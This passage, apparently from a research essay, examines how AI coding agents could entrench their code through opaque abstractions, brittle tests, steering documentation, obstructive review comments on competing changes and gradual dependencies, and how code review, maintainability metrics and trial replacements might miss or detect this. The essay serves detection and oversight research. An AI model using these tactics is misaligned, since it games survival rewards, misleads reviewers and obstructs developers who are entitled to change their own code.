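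Automation may have made such comments less common. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 68,892 pull requests from six GitHub projects. Reviewers there divided their attention more evenly between tests and production code. But after the projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically, discussion shifted sharply towards production code, and the median density of comments on tests fell to zero. The size of the shift varied between projects. A brittle test passes when the agent adds it, so an automatic check gives the reviewer no reason to open the file.

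### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Many of the agents' pull requests have no reviewer at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. This figure partly reflects which repositories use agents. Where Duma and colleagues could compare agents and people in the same repositories, the difference in human review almost vanished:

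| Pull requests in the same repositories | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews by AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

However, 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests.

Other studies report different amounts of discussion about agents' code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than pull requests from humans. Both findings can be true, since a few long discussions can raise the average even when most pull requests get no comments.

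People also seem to be reviewing all code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Since early 2024, human review comments per thousand lines have fallen for all types of pull request, and the rate for code without detectable AI involvement has dropped to about the rate for AI code.

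Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests by theme. The model's labels matched a human's on 79% of a sample. The largest share of comments, 38.5%, concerned whether the code worked and did the right thing. Another 14% concerned simplification and redundant code, 11.4% documentation, about 5% tests, and only 3.3% dependencies, imports and related clean-up. These shares don't show how many problems reviewers missed, but they suggest that reviewers rarely discuss new imports.

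Reviewers who know a project well are better placed to question a design. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 18.2% of the review comments by core developers, a project's main contributors, proposed an alternative solution. But reviewers may not think of an alternative when the code looks competent. Huang and colleagues found more redundant code in agents' pull requests than in people's, yet reviewers reacted less negatively to the agents' pull requests. They concluded that plausible-looking code can hide poor design choices.

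### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers mostly suggest fixes and seldom ask for explanations. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers often did this too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code, they were trying to understand it, as in "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" For code written by agents, the share was 17%.

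Asking an author to defend a design could expose one that nobody needs. Unfortunately, people ask for such a defense less often when an agent wrote the code, even though the agent may have had no reason for its design beyond imitating similar code.

AI reviewers also rarely mentioned consequences outside the diff. Of their 88,011 concrete code suggestions, only 658 (0.7%) concerned effects on the wider system. Developers adopted 6.5% of those. Human reviewers made too few such suggestions to compare, perhaps because problems with the wider system can seldom be fixed in a few lines.

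Developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions were followed by larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones, so an AI reviewer can make code harder to follow even when its suggestions are meant to improve it.

In 872 of the 928 conversations where an AI reviewed an agent's code, the agent reviewed its own code. Self-review is a poor safeguard because models can be lenient towards their own work.

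The data end in November 2025, and newer reviewers may do better. An AI reviewer with access to the whole repository could list every caller of `pricing` in seconds, a check few people would make for a one-line import. Whether it does depends largely on what the project's maintainers ask it to look for.

### What flat revert rates can show

If less careful review were letting bad designs through, more trouble might appear after merging. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for such trouble in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the study, output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. The study attributes a smaller rise, to about 1.46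 times, to the developers' own use of AI tools, but this estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt them.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by relying on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
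| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

But developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly.

The flat revert rate is useful evidence that the company didn't start merging a lot of code that soon proved unusable. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers also merge code. He et al. warn that these measures don't capture maintainability, and that a growing volume of pull requests can dilute the share of reverts. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, but pull requests per developer rose faster.

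Entrenched code could even keep the revert rate low. Nobody would revert `pricing` in its first month, because it works. A year later, reverting the change that introduced it would break its four callers. The developer who wants whole cents might give up without reverting anything, which wouldn't affect either rate. The study by He and colleagues also checked for bug fixes, but only for 7 or 14 days after a merge, which is far too short a time for most competing changes to arrive.

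### A verdict on each tactic

The verdicts below are inferences from this evidence, and they assume that somebody actually reads the pull request.

| Tactic | Does one diff show the problem? | Would a reviewer object? | Question that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque abstractions | Mostly, if they arrive together | Fairly likely | What would this look like without the extra layer? |
| Brittle tests | Yes | Sometimes, but rarely beside production code | Which correct rewrite would fail this test? |
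| Steering documentation | Yes, when the reason is missing | Unlikely | What result would show that this warning is wrong? |
| Comments against competing changes | No, they appear on other people's pull requests | Only the people in that discussion could | What exactly would satisfy this request? |
| Gradual dependencies | No | Very unlikely | How would we remove this? |

Opaque abstractions are probably the easiest tactic to notice, because they make the code hard for the reviewer herself to follow. If she has to open eight files to learn when `PriceContext` rounds a price, she can object that the code is confusing without knowing the project's history. She can ask the author to show the simplest version that behaves the same way and to explain why each additional layer in the submitted code is needed now.

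A human reviewer who has to read eight files to understand a change might still approve it, because an extra layer of code can look tidy even when it slows readers down. An AI reviewer is less likely to notice the problem, because it can read all eight files quickly and may never be confused. Layers added over many pull requests are also much harder to spot than a whole framework added in one.

The diff gives a reviewer nearly all the information she needs to spot a brittle test. In it, she can see the line that counts calls to the rounding helper next to the code it checks, and she can work out that any correct rewrite that works in whole cents would fail the test. Reviewers miss such tests mainly through inattention, though even careful readers miss some narrow tests, as the experts who checked SWE-bench Verified did. Putting large sets of tests in their own pull request might help, since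 reviewers comment more on test files when there is no production code beside them.

A reviewer can also see that a sentence such as "All amounts must go through `PriceContext`" gives no reason. But most rules in context files give none, so it looks normal, and it may be one line in a diff of several hundred. Haider and Zimmermann also describe the documentation comments on agents' pull requests as largely about gaps. A reviewer who is used to asking for more explanation may welcome a new rule without asking whether it is justified. Asking what would disprove the rule takes seconds, and a good warning will already contain the answer.

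The agent's review comments on a competing change don't appear in its own diff, so even a perfect review of the agent's code would miss them. The developer who wants whole cents sees them, as does anyone else who reads her pull request. They can tell whether a request is vague or excessive, but not whether the agent asks the same of everyone. If they ask what would satisfy the request, the agent has to name a specific test or result, or withdraw the objection. Developers ignored most suggestions from AI reviewers in the data from Zhong and colleagues, so such comments may have little effect unless the project requires the agent's approval.

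Gradual dependencies are probably the hardest to notice. Obstructive comments annoy somebody straight away, but a new import inconveniences nobody until someone tries to replace the module, and each import may be sensible when it is added. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that projects should protect their overall design through design documents and separate architecture reviews, because reviewing individual changes never did so reliably. This makes sense for dependencies, since a person who looks at all of a project's imports every few months can see them accumulating in a way that no single diff shows. The approach works less well if the agent also writes the design documents, because the agent could record its own module as the intended centre of the project.

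Asking "How would we remove this?" helps a reviewer find part of the problem without knowing about the earlier changes. In the case of the `notify` change, anyone who removed `pricing` would first have to find another place for the retry helper. Moving the helper to a `common` module now would take a few minutes. Asking the question about every import would be tedious, but a reviewer could ask it only about imports that don't match a module's purpose, such as an email module that imports `pricing` to retry a network request.

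## What maintainability metrics would show

Reviewers would probably miss a slow build-up of dependencies, because a diff shows one change at a time. A maintainability metric is a number computed from code or its history to predict how hard the code is to change. Metrics are a natural way to look for entrenchment because a program can compute them for the whole repository after every merge. But most of them measure how code is written, and two equally tidy modules can take very different amounts of work to replace.

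### Text, structure and history

Many metrics use only the text of the code. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. A function that makes no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. Duplication is the share of lines that exactly or nearly repeat other lines in the project.

The Maintainability Index combines several text scores. Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio calculates it as

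index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100/171),

where *G* is cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the number of lines, and *V* is Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators (such as + and =) and of the names and values they act on. A higher index is supposed to mean that the code is easier to maintain. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) explains that the original index ran from 171 down to negative numbers without limit. Microsoft saw no use in ranking terrible code, so it turned every negative score into 0 and rescaled the rest to run up to 100.

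yegor256, in *Maintainability Index*, quotes the researchers who devised the formula. They built about 50 statistical models and chose the one that seemed to suit the widest range of software. That version also counted comments. An early report on the index advised checking whether the coefficients suited each major system, but as van Deursen (2014) points out in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, Visual Studio simply kept the original constants.

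The index favours short functions. Suppose a plain pricing function has 40 lines, a volume of 1,000 and a complexity of 8, which gives it an index of 43. The agent replaces it with eight functions in eight files, each with 10 lines, a volume of 250 and a complexity of 2. Each has an index of 61. The average index rises by 18 points, although the code is twice as long and a reader has to open eight files to follow it.

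Metrics of structure, such as fan-in and propagation cost, count the connections between modules instead.

History metrics use the record of past changes. Churn is the amount of code added, changed or deleted in a period, often as a share of the module's size. If developers change 60 lines of a 300-line module in a year, its churn is 20%. Co-change measures how often two files change together. If 20 commits changed `orders` last year and 15 of them also changed `pricing`, the co-change share is 75%.

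### Erosion and verbosity in agents' code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of text scores for agents' code. It tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files, then requires support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into every function at the start has to keep reworking those functions.

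Orlanski and colleagues wanted to separate two kinds of decay, so they didn't use a combined score like the Maintainability Index. Their erosion score measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Each function *f* has a mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. Then

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions.

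The other score measures needless code:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines.

A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, and a line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

Suppose `pricing` has three functions with complexities of 12, 4 and 4 and lengths of 64, 16 and 16 lines. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its length, so the masses are 96, 16 and 16. Only the first function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 96/128 = 0.75. If the agent splits that function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls to 0. But the same callers depend on `pricing` and the same tests check its internal steps, so the module may be no easier to replace.

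Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Agents' code was thus 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, where verbosity is the share of lines that are needless. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, the function `main` grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

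The comparison is rough, because the agents wrote small programs from scratch, while the repositories were existing projects, some of them very large. Results also varied between models, with an average erosion of 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may differ again.

This decay appeared even though the benchmark didn't reward agents for code that survived. The figures are therefore a baseline, not evidence of entrenchment. If a researcher trained an agent with a survival reward and erosion rose in 77% of its programs, that would match the baseline, and the reward would have made no visible difference.

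Better scores don't guarantee better software either. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents to avoid verbose and over-engineered code. The prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the open-source repositories. But the share of checkpoints where its program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Why low churn can mislead

Teams often treat a module that rarely changes as healthy. *Measuring and Visualizing Code Stability*, a study of industrial software, describes heatmaps that show which parts of a product developers change most. Together with records of incoming defects, the maps indicate how stable the product is and whether some parts need more testing. A module that nobody edits would attract little attention on these maps.

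Yet successful entrenchment also produces low churn. If the developer who wants whole cents reads the warnings, counts the callers and gives up, `pricing` has no churn that year. It would also have none if it were excellent or if nobody used it. The survival studies by Rahman and colleagues have the same limitation, because code survival and low churn measure the same thing.

Entrenchment can also hide dependencies from co-change metrics. The whole-cents rewrite would change `pricing`, `orders` and `reports` together, but if nobody attempts it, no commit in the history shows that they are connected.

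Changes in the surrounding code are more informative. People who are afraid to edit a module usually work around it. Suppose customers report wrong totals twelve times in a year, and developers respond by adding nine corrections to `billing` and `reports` while nobody edits `pricing`. The low churn in `pricing` then looks much less healthy, because there was clearly demand for change. There could still be an innocent reason, such as a contract that forbids price changes until an audit is over, but a maintainer would know to ask why nobody edited `pricing`.

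### How each tactic would change the metrics

| Tactic | What would change | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual dependencies | Fan-in and propagation cost rise | The module is useful |
| Brittle tests | Tests and code change together more often | Developers add tests with every feature |
| Opaque abstractions | The number of files rises, complexity per function falls and the Maintainability Index may rise | Somebody sensibly divided a long function |
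| Steering documentation | Churn falls | The module works well |
| Comments against competing changes | Churn falls and reviews take longer | The changes were risky and the reviewer was careful |

Metrics would help most with gradual dependencies, the tactic that reviewers are least likely to notice. In the order service, propagation cost rose from 31% to 47%, and checking it after every merge would have flagged the import that caused most of the rise. A maintainer would then have to decide whether the dependency was justified, since a popular logging library would also have a high and rising fan-in.

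Brittle tests show up in the history of the test files. Suppose developers make ten changes to `pricing` that don't affect the prices it calculates. They might have to edit robust tests once, but brittle tests eight times. Counting only edits to existing tests excludes the most common innocent reason for changing a test file, which is adding new tests. However, this works only if people keep changing the module. If the tests have already discouraged them, there are too few changes to count.

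Opaque abstractions can improve the scores. The version of `pricing` with eight short functions scored 18 points higher on the Maintainability Index, and splitting a function removed all of its erosion. A maintainer who relied on these numbers might see the extra layers as an improvement. Total length would be a better warning sign, although it also grows when a program gains useful features.

Context files and review comments aren't part of the code, so they don't affect its complexity, duplication or fan-in. A comment beside the code could affect the version of the Maintainability Index that counted comments, but a false warning would count the same as a helpful explanation. The only trace of either tactic might be falling churn, which looks like an improvement.

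### Whether metrics predict maintenance work

*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) tested whether metrics agree with one another and predict the effort of maintaining a whole system. The metrics were the Maintainability Index, measures of structure, size and two code smells, which are patterns that suggest bad design. The test suits the question of entrenchment unusually well because it compared four systems that did nearly the same job but had different designs. If the job is the same, differences in effort come mostly from *x*, the effort that the function doesn't require. But with only four systems, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

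Critics of code metrics conclude from studies such as *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2012) that program size is the only reliable predictor of maintenance effort. Long functions also tend to be complex, which makes it hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of size. Dividing a metric by size doesn't solve this. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues found in *Revisiting the debate* that complexity per line is usually higher in short pieces of code, so the result still depends on length. They were more hopeful about using regression to separate the effects.

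Some researchers have found that coupling goes with better maintainability, while others have found the opposite. In three large open-source systems with more than 10,000 classes in total, none of 12 common metrics had a general correlation with maintenance effort.

That last comparison measured effort by the number of lines people revised, which works poorly for code that people avoid. If a developer spends a week studying `pricing` and then gives up, she has revised nothing, so her week counts as no effort. A metric could pass such a test and still rate an entrenched module as easy to maintain.

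The case for metrics is stronger for CodeHealth, which scores each file from 1 to 10 and deducts points for more than 25 kinds of code smell. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work, much of it by members of the same team, that linked low CodeHealth to higher maintenance costs, more defects and slower progress by developers new to the code. CodeHealth also matched experts' ratings better than the Maintainability Index did. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes CodeHealth, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Experts' ratings are also only opinions about how hard the code would be to change.

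### Giving the code to a second developer

A more direct test is to give the code to somebody else and measure how long they take to change it. Borg and colleagues did this in a controlled experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants wrote 76 solutions that added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 other participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

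| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code, so the experiment can't rule out a useful speedup or a noticeable slowdown. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants also took breaks or worked in several sessions, so the researchers had to replace many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

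The experiment is good evidence that AI-assisted code is not much harder to maintain, at least when it was written with the assistants of late 2024, which mostly completed code or answered questions while a person stayed in charge. It is much weaker evidence about current coding agents. The developers also had no reason to make their code hard to replace, and the second group extended it instead of replacing it.

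A good CodeHealth score can mislead because it is an average over the code, so it can rise even as the amount of code grows. One participant who relied heavily on AI added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500, and the score rose to 8.88, the second-highest of the first phase. Most of the new lines may have been harmless, since roughly 90% were comments, tests and a large styling library.

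### Giving the code to another agent

Agents make it easier to run the same kind of test on many more changes. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) removed the bodies of selected functions from existing projects, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them. The study kept rewrites that passed the old tests and didn't already solve the next task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the original human-written ones.

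The experiment covered four models and four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer tasks when it started from agent code, with a gap of up to 13.1 percentage points. The clearest exception, a gain of 6.2 points, came from only 16 tasks.

Patel and colleagues then examined tasks that an agent had solved from one starting point but not the other. Small changes in how the agent's code checked its input or handled errors helped to predict which version would succeed, while the complexity, Halstead volume and length of the rewritten functions didn't. When an agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, the agent's function might return an empty value where the human one reported an error. Other code can come to depend on such behaviour, yet the usual text scores would barely differ between the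 two versions.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task both on top of the developers' earlier changes and on top of their own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, their success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes.

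Most of the damage came from earlier mistakes. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing tests from an earlier task. The disadvantage disappeared in pairs where the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests and the new task wasn't already solved. In those pairs, agents finished the new task without breaking earlier ones 2.7 percentage points more often on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

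This seems to conflict with the experiment by Patel and colleagues, in which agent code passed the old tests and still caused trouble. The studies used different models, projects and tests, and passing the tests doesn't prove that two functions behave identically. Either way, wrong or subtly different behaviour seems to be a bigger problem for later agents than untidy code.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its complexity and the number of modules it affected, made the next task harder. None had a clear effect, but the estimates are very uncertain because the agent failed on its own code after succeeding on the developers' code in only 36 cases. Given these results, a typical difference in the number of affected modules could do anything from reducing the odds of such a failure by a third to increasing them more than fivefold.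 The original changes were also small, with a median of 17 lines. The experiment therefore can't show that spreading dependencies is harmless, particularly for somebody who wants to replace the whole module.

### A trial replacement

The most direct way to measure how hard a module is to replace is to replace it. Maintainers would ask a developer or agent with no connection to the original author to write a new `pricing` module on a separate branch, with no obligation to merge it. They would record how long it took, how many files outside the module had to change, and how many tests failed even though the new code was correct (the rewrite-failure share). To check that the new module works, they could replay past orders or run independently written tests.

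To separate *f*, the effort the function requires, from *x*, the maintainers also need the cost of replacing a simpler module that does the same job. Once the first developer has written such a module, a different developer can try replacing that one in turn. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Agent's `pricing` | Simpler `pricing` |
|---|---|---|
| Time to replace it | 12 days | 4 days |
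| Other files changed | 9 | 2 |
| Tests that wrongly failed | 30 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The simpler module suggests that *f* is about four days, which leaves eight days for *x*. Entrenchment then accounts for 8/12, or 67%, of the time needed to replace the agent's module. The other rows suggest what took up those eight days.

If the person organising the trial gives developers a complete list of the behaviour to preserve, the comparison will be fairer, but the developers won't have to discover that behaviour themselves, which may be the largest part of the work. It would be better to have each developer work it out and record that time separately.

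People also work at very different speeds, so one trial per module is weak evidence. If replacement times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, it would take about eight developers on each version to detect a threefold difference reliably. Few companies would pay for that. A company could instead have agents replace many modules, then ask people to try the few that the agents found hardest. The agents' results would probably understate how much opaque abstractions slow people down, since confusing code seems to slow people more than it slows agents.

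An ordinary trial would also miss much of the effect of steering documentation, because the organiser has already told the developer to replace `pricing`. Measuring it requires the experiment with different context files, and measuring obstructive review comments requires the matched-strictness test.

Companies that train coding agents could build trial replacements into the reward. They could reduce an agent's reward when another agent needed a long time to replace its code, instead of rewarding lines that survive simulated maintenance. They would have to compare solutions to the same task, or agents would lose reward for doing difficult work. They would also have to check the whole program, because an agent could make `pricing` easy to replace by moving most of the calculation into `orders` and `billing`.
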